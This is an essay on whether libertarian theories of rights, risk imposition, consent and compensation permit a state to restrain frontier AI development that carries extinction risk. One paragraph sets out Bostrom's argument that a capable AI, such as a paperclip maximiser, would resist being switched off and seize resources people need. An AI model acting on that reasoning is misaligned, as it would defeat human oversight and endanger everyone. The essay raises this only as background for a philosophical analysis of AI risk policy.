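# Libertarian rights-based arguments for state action against existential risk from AI

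## What do libertarians believe, and why is AI risk hard for them?

Libertarianism is a family of political philosophies that set strict limits on the use of force, whether by governments or anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, libertarians accept forcing people to respect others' rights, but not forcing them to serve the good of society or even their own good. Most conclude that governments should stay out of voluntary dealings between adults, and they object to licensing laws and much other economic regulation. A government that decided which artificial intelligence (AI) systems a company could build would seem to be a clear example of what they oppose.

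Some philosophers and computer scientists believe that advanced AI could kill every human being. If so, it threatens the most basic right that libertarians recognise, for everyone at once. Whether libertarian principles then permit or even require a state to restrain AI development depends on what those principles are, and libertarians disagree about them.

### Rights and force

A negative right obliges other people to leave its holder alone, but not to provide her with anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, an entry on the Harvard philosopher who gave libertarianism its best-known academic defence, illustrates this with a woman who wants to scratch her nose. She has no duty to refrain, and everyone else has an enforceable duty not to stop her, but nobody has to scratch it for her. On this view, the right to life likewise forbids others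 to kill her but does not entitle her to rescue or medicine. So a libertarian complaint against an AI company has to be that the company does something to people, not just that it failed to make the world safer when it could have.

Many libertarians trace these rights to self-ownership, the claim that each person has the same rights over their own body and labour that an owner has over property. This explains why a boxing match is not an assault, even if the punches are identical, since the boxers agreed to them. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, self-ownership includes a right to compensation when others use one's person without consent, and a right to restrain people who are about to do so. The right to restrain matters most for AI, because people who could act only after being harmed could do nothing about a harm that killed them.

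Self-ownership leads readily to the non-aggression principle, the rule that people may use force only against someone who has started or threatened force or fraud. The blog Bet On It points out that children learn a version of it early, that whoever threw the first punch is to blame. Murray Rothbard, the American economist who made the principle the one axiom of his system, applied it to governments too. In the Mises Institute's *Property and Exchange*, a chapter of his book *For a New Liberty*, he describes taxation as robbery and conscription as slavery.

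Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treated such rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person that hold even when breaking them would produce a better result overall. In his example, a mob is burning and killing its way through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. The punishment would be wrong even though it would lead to fewer rights violations. Nozick rejected the opposing view, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", that one may violate some rights in order to reduce the total number of violations. A libertarian therefore cannot defend an AI law simply by showing that it would reduce the number of people who die wrongfully. It also matters whose rights the law would infringe, and whether those people were themselves doing wrong.

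Libertarians also see coercion where others barely notice it. The Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* argues that a seat belt law coerces even a driver who would wear one anyway, because she is not free to change her mind. By the same reasoning, a rule requiring AI companies to test their systems would coerce even a company that already ran every test.

### Three camps, and Mill

Individualist anarchists like Rothbard believe that even the smallest state violates rights and that people should buy protection privately. Rothbard objected to taxation and to the state's monopoly on protection, which it maintains by suppressing or controlling competitors. An anarchist may agree that a reckless AI company threatens everyone's life but still deny that a government is the right body to stop it.

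Nozick devoted the whole first part of his book to this objection. He defended a minimal state, one limited to protecting people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. He imagined people without a government hiring agencies to protect them. The agencies merge or strike agreements until one of them dominates each territory. The dominant agency then forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods, and compensates the outsiders by protecting them too. Nozick argued that the agency could become a state in this way without violating anyone's rights. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains, the agency does not have to show that the outsiders have actually wronged a client. Nozick's minimal state therefore depends on banning an activity because of its risk alone.

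Commentators disagree about whether Nozick's minimal state may collect taxes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Nozick as allowing taxes for police, courts and an army, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that his minimal state imposes no taxes, not even to fund the protection of rights. If the stricter reading is correct, a Nozickian AI regulator would have to rely on subscriptions and fees.

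Classical liberals also want a small government, but they would let it do more. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought a state could make people pay for basic police services. Milton Friedman, another economist, accepted some state action against what he called neighborhood effects, which economists now usually call externalities. These are costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people outside the transaction and are missing from its price. The standard example is factory smoke that dirties the washing of people nearby. Classical liberals also tend to accept taxes for some public goods. Nobody can be kept from enjoying a public good, and one person's use does not leave less for others, so people are tempted not to pay for it. An army that repels an invasion, for example, protects households that refused to contribute as well as those that paid. Rothbard rejected these exceptions and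 complained that Friedman's left almost nothing of the original principle.

John Stuart Mill fits none of these camps comfortably. His harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and notes from Pomona College describe it as quite similar to what Nozick endorsed. But Mill expressly declined to argue from abstract right. He rejected the idea of natural rights that exist before any law, and valued liberty for what it does for human well-being, or utility. A follower of Mill can therefore weigh the lives that might be lost to AI against the benefits of letting people experiment. Nozick's side constraints forbid this weighing when the people who would be made worse off have done nothing wrong.

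### What could go wrong, and who would be to blame

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses much the same definition and credits it to the philosopher Toby Ord. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death, that humanity would survive. For a libertarian, the two differ in remedy as well as scale, because survivors of a catastrophe can sue for damages, while extinction would leave no plaintiffs or courts. Permanent subjection would also be an existential disaster, even if it killed nobody, and an argument based on the right not to be killed would not cover that case.

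AI could cause a disaster in several ways. People might misuse it, and Kasirzadeh's examples of malicious use include cyber attacks and AI-enabled drones. A developer might negligently release a powerful system after too little testing. Or a system might act against its makers' wishes, the possibility philosophers have discussed most. Nick Bostrom's argument for this possibility combines two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The second is that a system can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls plenty of resources. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would therefore have a reason to stop people from turning it off, and to use up things they need to live, even without malice. How likely this is remains in dispute.

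The non-aggression principle requires an aggressor, who is easier to identify in some routes to catastrophe than in others. When a terrorist uses an AI system to kill, the terrorist is the obvious aggressor, and the company that built the system may say that it sold a tool. When humans lose control of the system, no one intended the result. Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an ordinary shock makes it collapse. It might then be impossible to identify anyone whose act caused the deaths.

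AI risk is hard for libertarians in large part because companies could endanger everyone through voluntary agreements. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem at first to behave as libertarians think companies should. They buy chips, rent buildings and hire engineers by agreement, without using force against anyone. Yet if the danger is real, it is the largest possible externality, because it falls on billions of people who were not party to any of those agreements. The remedies that libertarians normally prefer to regulation would work poorly here. No company could get consent from everyone on earth or compensate the dead. A private protection agency would also have trouble getting anyone to pay, since preventing extinction would save people whether or not they had paid.

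### An argument in five steps

A libertarian case for state action has to get from these facts to a permission to use force. The simplest version runs as follows.

1. Developing frontier AI exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Exposing people to such a risk without their consent violates their rights.
3. People may use force to prevent violations of rights.
4. The state is the proper agent to use that force.
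5. The state would do more good than harm by using it.

If all five claims are true, the state may restrain the development of frontier AI. A libertarian can reject any of them. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can reject the first, which is a factual claim, without addressing the philosophical questions. The second is harder to assess. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some chance of death without asking them, and hardly any libertarian would ban driving, so anyone defending the claim has to explain why imposing some risks wrongs people while other risks are part of ordinary life.

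Allowing preventive force is less controversial, at least in the abstract. Rothbard's definition of aggression includes threats of violence as well as violence itself. The International Encyclopedia of Political Science (2011) likewise describes the one libertarian exception to the ban on force as covering both prevention and punishment. Libertarians will dispute whether a company training a model threatens anybody in the sense the exception requires. The company is not pointing a gun at anyone, and it may sincerely believe its product is safe.

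Anarchists reject the fourth step, if they haven't already rejected an earlier one. Nearly all libertarians distrust governments, so they could challenge the fifth step, which concerns good and harm. Many of them draw on public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two of its lessons: voters have little reason to inform themselves, and policies often spread costs thinly over the public for the benefit of a well-connected few. A rights-based argument needs the fifth step because permission to use force is not in itself a reason to use it. And a state that made the danger worse, for example by taking over the most dangerous projects, would be exposing people to a risk of death without their consent, which is what the argument condemns the companies for doing.

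The five steps show at most that the state may act. Showing that it must act is much harder, because Nozick and the anarchists agree that having a right does not entail having a right to its protection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a right to protection is a positive right, and positive rights arise only from some special dealing between people, usually a contract. A stranger therefore cannot demand protection as a paying client can, however much danger he is in.

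### Defending rights and overriding them

In the five-step argument, the state defends rights. The developer never had a right to impose the danger, so the state doesn't violate the developer's rights by stopping it. One could also defend the same policy by granting that the developer is within its rights and claiming that the state may override those rights because the alternative is so terrible.

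The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which gently pushing an innocent person to the ground would save ten innocent lives. The person threatens nobody, so the push cannot count as defence, and full self-ownership forbids it. Many people find that hard to accept when ten lives are at stake, and it is no easier to accept when eight billion are. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

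An argument for overriding rights could justify more force than the five steps do. Defending rights justifies force against those who create the danger, while overriding them could also justify force against people who have done nothing. The government could draft an engineer to inspect AI systems, for example, or take a landowner's property for that purpose. This makes the argument more powerful but also much more alarming to a libertarian, since governments have often had emergencies to cite.

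Rothbard would have refused the exception altogether. He imagined a society that takes great pleasure in executing redheads, and insisted that the executions would still be murder however much the public enjoyed them. Few people would disagree, but the benefit in his example is only pleasure. The example doesn't address the case where violating somebody's rights keeps everyone alive, including the people whose rights are violated.

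## When does exposing people to risk violate their rights?

The second step of the five-step argument holds that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent violates their rights. Libertarians have little trouble classifying harms that happen. A man who breaks your arm has committed what Nozick calls a boundary crossing, an act that intrudes on the area a person's rights protect. Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm without their consent, whether or not the harm follows. It is harder to classify because a man who nearly breaks your arm has not injured it.

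### Driving and Russian roulette

If every imposed risk violates rights, then rights forbid most of ordinary life. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) describes someone who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, each time exposing Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Jones never agreed to this, so each drive would violate Jones's rights, as would flying a plane over Jones's house. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, citing the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War.

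If only actual harm violates rights, a stranger could put a revolver to Jones's head, spin the cylinder and pull the trigger without violating Jones's rights, as long as the gun didn't fire. The level of risk alone does not explain why this is worse than driving. A revolver with one bullet and a million chambers would be exactly as dangerous as the Sunday drive, yet many people would permit the drive and forbid the stranger to pull the trigger.

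Nozick considered a compromise: a risk violates someone's rights only if its expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) exceeds some fixed amount. But natural-rights theorists have always held that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £10,000 is an expected loss of one penny, so it is hard to see why the theft would violate the owner's rights but imposing the risk would not. Nozick could find no principled way for the tradition to say which risks are too great, and he turned to compensation instead.

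Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that theories of natural rights in the style of John Locke can be both too restrictive and too permissive. Although people associate these theories with leaving business alone, applying them consistently to pollution would seriously restrict what Lockeans usually regard as individual freedom. Yet the same theories may permit too much when a risk never leads to damage, since nobody's property has suffered. Railton thought this second problem was especially troubling for those who base rights on respect for persons.

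Rothbard accepted the strict result for pollution, and wrote that the remedy was "simply to enjoin anyone from injecting pollutants into the air". In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2012) imagines a pollutant that comes from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toasters, and whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If it lands on your skin without your permission, it infringes your ownership of your body. If every such infringement is as hard to justify as taking your spare kidney, then most industry and transport would have to stop, and perhaps most fires too, which would leave people with very little liberty.

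A milder theory of rights would not necessarily help. Freiman, in *Trivial Rights Infringements*, observes that the liberal philosopher John Rawls, like Nozick, gave bodily integrity and personal property priority over other social goods. A particle of exhaust in a neighbour's lungs is therefore as much a problem for Rawls as for Nozick. Freiman concludes that philosophers should move towards utilitarianism, which permits trivial infringements because they do trivial harm and considerable good. A libertarian who objects to AI risk on grounds of rights has to explain, without moving towards utilitarianism, why playing Russian roulette on someone violates their rights but driving near them does not.

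### Making protection depend on the stakes

The left-libertarian philosophers Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka began with full self-ownership, roughly the strongest rights over oneself that everyone can have at the same time. They admitted that this has odd results. For example, you violate a stranger's rights if, while putting out a dangerous fire, you accidentally send a chip of stone flying and it flicks the stranger's hand a hundred yards away. To avoid such results, they suggested that a libertarian could make exceptions for very improbable harms, trivial harms, harms nobody could reasonably foresee, and acts with enormous benefits.

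Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, replies that an exception for small probabilities permits far too much. A state could run a lottery that took organs from the losers, as long as each person's chance of losing was low enough. A tiny increase in risk that crossed the cutoff would matter enormously, while a much larger increase that stayed below it would not matter at all. The exception also applies regardless of how many people face the risk. A carcinogen with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing anyone who inhales it would be permitted whether one person or a billion inhaled it.

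He proposes that the protection should vary with the seriousness of the infringement. To be permissible, an act that harms someone might have to do, say, twenty times as much good as harm. You could take a stranger's tennis racket to fight off an attacker, but not her kidney to save a life. Flying a plane would be permissible, but a game of roulette at the same odds would not, because the flight does much more good.

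If small infringements are permissible for large gains, self-ownership is no longer what libertarians have understood it to be. The state may, for example, tax a rich man who would hardly notice in order to help someone in serious need. Sobel also asks who decides how serious an infringement is. If the measure is objective, others could overrule the owner about what happens to her own body, which is hard to reconcile with her owning it. But if her own attitude decides, people who don't much mind an infringement get little protection from it, and libertarians can no longer promise everyone the same liberties. This second difficulty matters less when the risk is death, since nearly everyone minds dying a great deal.

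The factor of twenty is only an illustration, but suppose we apply it to an AI project with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, so the project would have to do as much good as saving 1.6 billion lives. That is a very demanding standard, but someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might claim that the project meets it, so the developer may be justified on this view.

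Some libertarians find even that too lenient. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* reports the philosopher Nicola Mulkeen's objection that the proposal would allow severe harm to a few people whenever the gain to society was twenty times as large. The column suggests confining the trade-off to trivial infringements but does not endorse the result. This restriction would still allow flights but would no longer excuse the AI developer, provided that a 1% chance of death is not trivial.

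McCarthy defends a similar view in terms of rights. He thinks that people have a right against others imposing risks of harm on them, but that others may sometimes infringe it, just as you may take a small amount of an absent neighbour's medicine to save your life if you compensate her later. The greater the burden on the person at risk, the more good the risk must do to be justified. McCarthy measures this burden by multiplying each harm by its probability, so for a woman with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of immediate death is about as bad as the certain loss of five months. At the top of his scale are risks that no amount of good would justify in normal circumstances, such as exposure to high levels of radiation. He doesn't say where a 1% chance of death would fall, but few people would let a company shorten their life by five months to launch a product.

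McCarthy suggests that people's reactions to the Russian roulette case are responses to the player's intentions. Part of the point of the game is that Jones might die, whereas the driver merely foresees the danger. An AI company resembles the driver in this respect, since it doesn't want a catastrophe. So the case against it has to depend on the size of the risk and on what benefits the company produces by imposing it.

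### Elbow room, necessity and vagueness

All these proposals assume that an itchy particle infringes a right, and then look for a reason to excuse it. Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, rejects the assumption. He argues that rights would be pointless if people could not exercise them, so any sensible account has to leave everyone some elbow room. On his account, a person who starts a car in her driveway or grills in her backyard affects the neighbours but does not cross a boundary, so the neighbours' rights can remain as strong as libertarians claim.

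This answer is attractive to libertarians because it limits rights for the sake of liberty, not social welfare. But it leaves open how much room people need. One could look to custom, which permits barbecues, but Sobel warns that under the same customs, some redistributive taxation is compatible with property rights.

Still, a 1% chance of killing everyone is hard to justify as elbow room. The neighbours tolerate one another's smoke because each of them gains from being able to light a fire. But if a hundred companies each took an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving, so people could not all have this freedom and expect to live to benefit from it.

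Mulkeen's own answer, as the Mises Institute column describes it, appeals to necessity. People can't live without breathing out carbon dioxide and spreading germs, so they have no reasonable alternative and do no wrong. She extends this to what people need for a normal life, though the column notes that libertarians may dislike letting convention decide what is normal. However that is decided, an engineer can live and work without training a more powerful model. A developer could claim necessity only by arguing that humanity needs advanced AI to survive some other danger.

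Flanigan (2020), in *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership*, denies that libertarians need a precise line. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Likewise, "acceptable risk" may be vague but still useful. She also argues that a theory can remain justified even if it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Her reply to the demand for an exact cutoff seems right, and it suits the AI case well, since one can condemn a clearly excessive risk without knowing where excess begins. It does less to explain the million-chamber revolver, because the drive and the game have identical odds and so a vague boundary between high and low probabilities cannot separate them.

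For the unclear cases, Flanigan considers a rule of caution, under which people refrain from imposing risks when they are reasonably uncertain whether those risks are acceptable. She concedes that "reasonably uncertain" may itself be vague. Under this rule, a developer who doubts whether a model is safe enough should hold it back. But libertarians will insist that the rule also applies to officials, in which case officials who doubt whether they may use force against the developer should hesitate too.

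### Small risks that add up

In *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie (1986) thinks that Nozick's problem about where to draw the line has an answer, but that rights theories fail for a deeper reason. They test an action by considering each individual's claims separately. In his example, a method of disposing of chemical waste endangers many separately owned farms. If a single corporation owned all the farms, its rights would forbid the method. Dividing the land among many farmers seems to remove the violation, although the method is just as objectionable. McKerlie thinks a right against risk would not help, because one would still have to decide how much risk it forbids.

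He also describes two ways of evading a limit on risk. Someone could perform a series of acts that each fall below the limit but together put one person in great danger, or several people could each perform one of the acts. Both could happen in AI. A company could divide a dangerous project into ten thousand steps, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and defend each step as no riskier than an ordinary drive. Or ten companies could each stay within the limit while their combined risk exceeded it.

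McKerlie believes that a rights theory can deal with these two cases more easily than with the farms, since it could stop testing each act separately and still consider one victim at a time. A libertarian who follows him would judge the company's project as a whole. The case of the ten companies is harder, because none of them created most of the danger.

### A 1% chance of killing everyone

Suppose the probability that AI will cause human extinction is 1%, though nobody knows the real figure. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person would bear a 1% risk of death. Each would have a serious complaint even if nobody else existed, so there is no need to add up small complaints across the population. The problem of the farms therefore does not arise. In Sobel's carcinogen example, by contrast, a billion people each face a one-in-a-billion risk. One of them can be expected to die, but none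 has much of a complaint of their own.

This complaint does not depend on extinction. A poison certain to kill one person in every hundred, chosen at random, would expose each person in advance to the same risk of death as a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than 80 million deaths needs a further argument.

Häggström gives an example with the same odds. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that month. Häggström acknowledges that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, and that its benefits would far exceed five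 minutes saved. He thinks the comparison still favours restraint, because many more lives are at stake and because the driver at least asked his passengers. The larger benefits still matter, though, and a passenger on the way to hospital with a heart attack might tell the driver to jump.

Official safety limits give some idea of how much risk governments think a person may have to bear for other people's benefit. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the limit for a member of the public at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and regarded 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that people living nearby already face.

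These are yearly figures, so the comparison depends on how long the danger lasts. A 1% risk within one year is a hundred times the British limit. Spread evenly over a decade, it is ten times the limit, and over a century it would equal the limit. A libertarian has no reason to treat regulators' figures as the boundary of anyone's rights, particularly since officials choose them partly by weighing costs against benefits. But the figures are evidence that a 1% risk over a few years is well outside what people normally impose on strangers.

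The trivial-risk objection is that if imposing a risk from AI violates rights, then so does driving. The objection has little force against a 1% risk, which is ten thousand times the risk from one Sunday drive. But a driver who goes out every week for fifty years exposes Jones to a total risk of about 1 in 400, which is uncomfortably close to 1%. Anyone who would allow those drives but forbid the AI project will probably have to appeal to the elbow-room argument that Jones can drive too.

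If the total risk from AI were 1 in a million, each person's complaint would be no stronger than Jones's on a single Sunday. Yet Häggström calculates that the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He is reluctant to condemn the project on this calculation alone, because philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. To condemn it, a libertarian would have to add up risks across people, which McKerlie thinks a rights theory can't do. So the individual complaint seems to fade somewhere between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 1 in a million, with no exact cutoff. As the risk shrinks, the project's usefulness and the alternatives to it will matter more.

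A separate limit for each release would also protect people poorly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2% for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that if every new model were allowed its own 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. If the risks are independent, this would happen at the thirty-fifth release.

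### Could people consent?

If people had agreed to the risk from AI, it would not violate their rights at any probability, just as the risks of an experiment don't violate the rights of a volunteer who agreed to them. Using AI products, as hundreds of millions of people do, does not amount to such an agreement. Someone who pays for a chatbot has agreed to buy a service, not to have her life put at risk by the development of its successors, and she can't escape that risk by cancelling her subscription. Some users are unconcerned about the risk, but as Sobel says, not minding something much is different from consenting to it.

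Benefiting from a risky activity doesn't show consent to the risk either. Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone with it. He denied that a resident who had enjoyed listening was obliged to give up a day to take his turn. If the benefit doesn't oblige him to give up a day, it can hardly give the neighbours permission to endanger his life.

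Asking every person on earth for consent would give each of them a veto, which would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything less is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Many democrats would accept that, but a libertarian would not, because a majority cannot give away the rights of the people it outvotes, and voters in one country certainly can't give away the rights of people in another.

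A developer might reply that no one can have a duty to obtain consent that is impossible to obtain. That reply works for the Sunday driver, but only because the risk he imposes is small enough to impose without asking. It would not help a surgeon who wanted to operate on a healthy stranger he could not contact. Governments have also ignored the problem of consent. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the American bomb project studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. They thought it very unlikely but were not certain, and the government went ahead without asking the rest of the world.

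The developer's best remaining argument is that people would agree if they understood what was on offer. You may push a man out of the path of a bus without asking, because he would obviously want you to. Aaronson defends his 2% similarly, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. If building AI lowered each person's overall chance of dying, they would all have a reason to accept it. But they are not all in the same position. A man with a terminal illness might gladly take a 1% risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy woman of twenty might refuse. A libertarian can't settle this by comparing what each stands to gain. The man has a right to buy a cure from a willing seller, but if producing it imposes a risk that violates the woman's rights, he and the seller can't waive those rights for her.

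## When may a risky activity be banned, and who is owed compensation?

A developer who can't get everyone's consent might offer to pay people instead. In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick examines how far payment can replace consent. He begins by asking why a society should ever forbid someone to cross another person's boundary if he compensates her, and why it should ever let him cross without her prior consent. Forbidding an act, in this sense, means punishing whoever does it as well as making him pay for the damage.

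Full compensation is a payment that leaves the victim no worse off, in her own view, than she would have been if the act had never happened. Nozick assumes she takes sensible steps to limit her losses. If a builder makes a hole in your roof and you leave it open all winter, he owes you for the roof but not for the ruined carpets.

He openly ignores some difficulties in working out how well off she would otherwise have been, including what to say if her position would have got worse the next day anyway. This matters for AI because a company could argue that a rival was about to build the same dangerous system, so its own work left nobody worse off. If the rival could argue the same, neither would owe anything, although between them they had created the whole danger.

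### Why forbid anything?

Punishment is partly a response to offenders who escape. Let *p* be the probability that the police catch a thief. If they catch him, he pays compensation (*C*), suffers the distress of a trial (*D*) and covers the cost of catching and trying him (*E*). If they don't, he keeps his gain (*G*). Having to compensate his victims will probably not deter him when

*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

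Suppose an offender has a 10% chance of being caught. He would lose £1,500 in total if caught and gain £1,000 if not, so his expected loss is £150 and his expected gain is £900. The law therefore needs a penalty as well as compensation.

Even if the police caught everyone, a rule of "cross and pay" would divide the gains from exchange unfairly. Say a film company would pay up to £1,000 to use your field for a day, and you would accept anything over £200. If the company has to ask, you will agree on a price in between. If it can use the field first and pay full compensation later, it pays £200 and keeps the whole £800 gain. Nozick calls the price you would have agreed on "market compensation", and thinks the best way to find it is to let the two sides bargain.

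Nozick's most original argument is that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding some acts because people would fear them even if victims were always compensated. A man who hears that his neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will give you $2,000", he will spend the month afraid. An attacker could perhaps pay his victim for her fear as well as for her arm. Nobody would pay the many people who were afraid but never attacked, because their fear came from living under a system that allowed such attacks, not from any particular attacker. The argument does not cover every boundary crossing, because few people would dread someone borrowing their car if they knew they would be paid in full for the inconvenience.

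He admits that the argument may not be very deep. People who grew up among random assaults might learn to put up with them, and then they would not feel the fear that justified the ban.

Some injuries, most obviously death, may be impossible to compensate. A rule that permits injuries only if the victim is fully compensated would in practice forbid these.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the chapter with a distinction from legal theory. A property rule lets an owner refuse, while a liability rule lets other people go ahead as long as they compensate the owner. On this reading, Nozick treats a right in itself as protected only by a liability rule, and obstacles to compensation turn it into a power to refuse. This is surprising, according to the encyclopedia, because Nozick says elsewhere in the book that nobody may use people without their consent. Even in this chapter, he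 concedes that "cross and pay" treats people as means. The tension matters less when the harm is death, because both kinds of rule then forbid the killing.

### Why not forbid everything?

If society punished every boundary crossing without consent, it would have to punish accidents, and well-meaning people would live in fear of the law. Consent is also sometimes impossible or too expensive to get. Nozick imagines that the person you need to ask is in the middle of a six-month vow of silence in a monastery, or that you know your act will affect somebody but can't find out whom without an expensive survey of the whole population. Such an act may be so useful that it could easily pay for the damage it does, and forbidding it would lose those benefits.

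The most efficient rule would allow any act that people don't fear whenever getting their consent first would cost more than compensating them afterwards. Nozick rejects this rule as too permissive, since it would allow boundary crossings for marginal benefits. He adds that requiring the benefits to be "great enough" is little help unless society has some way of deciding when they are. He admits that he has found no precise principle.

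A risky act may never harm anyone, so society has to decide how to treat the risk itself. It could ban the act, allow it if the risk-taker compensates anyone he actually harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes, harmed or not. Nozick thinks the last policy may be the fairest but expects it to require an enormous amount of administration. He also considers the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each of them gains the same freedom. This suggestion is close to Mack's idea of elbow room. Nozick notes that such an arrangement is unfair to children who die before they can use the freedom themselves.

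### Two duties to compensate

So far, the person who creates the risk pays. But the chapter adds that people who ban a risky activity to make themselves safer may owe compensation to those they stop.

Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can know that in advance. If other people forbid him to drive, they become safer but put him at a disadvantage, because in a society built around cars he now needs taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick's principle of compensation allows them to impose the ban only if they compensate him for this disadvantage. Roark (2007) gives illustrative figures in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*. If driving is worth $13,000 a year to a normal person and running a car costs $8,000, the epileptic should receive $5,000 a year.

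The two duties also require different amounts of compensation. Someone who damages another person's property has to restore the owner to the position she would otherwise have been in. Those who impose a ban owe compensation only for disadvantage, which Nozick measures against the normal situation in society. In his example, neighbours can stop a manufacturer from using a cheap but dangerous process without paying for his lost profits, because he can still earn a living in other ways, as most people do. You also owe nothing to a man you stop, in self-defence, from playing Russian roulette on you.

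Nozick first tried to limit the principle to activities that almost everyone does, such as driving. But one can describe Russian roulette as "having fun", which everyone does, so he instead made compensation depend on whether a ban disadvantages the person it stops. Oddly, this leads him to think that perhaps people should compensate a man for stopping if he could enjoy nothing in life except playing roulette on them with a gun of 100,000 chambers, though Nozick calls this supposition extravagant.

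The film company had to bargain with you, but Nozick argues that the neighbours shouldn't have to bargain with the manufacturer, because they would be buying only relief from a danger the manufacturer created. He calls an exchange unproductive when the buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had never existed, and the seller planned the act only to sell a promise not to do it. Examples include a protection racket and a neighbour who draws up plans for a hideous building only so that you will pay him to drop them.

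Handfield distinguishes three cases in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*. If the people imposing a ban would have gained from trading with the person they stop, they owe him market compensation. If he sincerely wants to do something risky, and they would gain only safety from his stopping, they owe him compensation for the disadvantage the ban causes him. If he threatens to do it only so that they will pay him not to, they owe him nothing.

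### May people ban a frontier training run?

Nozick's chapter does not mention AI, so what follows is a reconstruction of what his principles imply for a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Suppose again that the run has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The condition about harms beyond compensation fits best. Nozick considered paying a dead person's relatives or favourite charity, but saw obvious flaws in this as far as the dead person was concerned. Extinction would remove the relatives and the charities too. So society can't let the developer go ahead on condition that it compensates people if something goes wrong. This does not quite establish that society may ban the run, since a developer that could afford it might pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk, though it is unclear whether any company could.

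Deterrence would also fail, because no one would be left to catch the offender after extinction. The developers would die with everyone else, which gives them a reason for caution that a thief lacks. But they would bear only a tiny fraction of the loss, while expecting a large share of any profits.

Nozick's argument from fear is harder to apply to extinction. In his example, some people are attacked and compensated, while others are only afraid. Extinction would make everyone a victim, and if the run went well, nobody would be paid for having been afraid. His argument requires such uncompensated fear, but many people don't feel it because they have never heard of the danger or don't believe in it. Nozick also notes that a low enough probability may remove the fear of a terrible outcome, and he asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of money. By that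 logic, a company could gain permission for a dangerous run by reassuring people with advertisements.

Nozick's next chapter avoids this result. He describes someone who uses a very unreliable method to decide which suspected wrongdoers to punish, but only once every ten years. A practice this rare would not frighten society in general, but Nozick thinks others may still stop it. Fear can therefore help justify a ban but isn't required. A developer who trained a dangerous model in secret would frighten nobody, but the secrecy would not make the training run more acceptable.

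The objection about unfair division of gains also applies. If the developer could go ahead after paying people just enough to compensate them for the danger, it would keep the entire surplus from a venture that risked everyone else's lives. Customers might benefit too, but they would pay for what they received.

Asking eight billion people for permission before a training run would be extremely expensive, and the run might have large benefits. Nozick gives these reasons for letting people act first and compensate others later, but they are weaker when later compensation is impossible.

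On balance, his reasons support banning a run with a 1% chance of extinction, but not one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. The chapter gives no threshold between the two.

### What would the ban's supporters owe?

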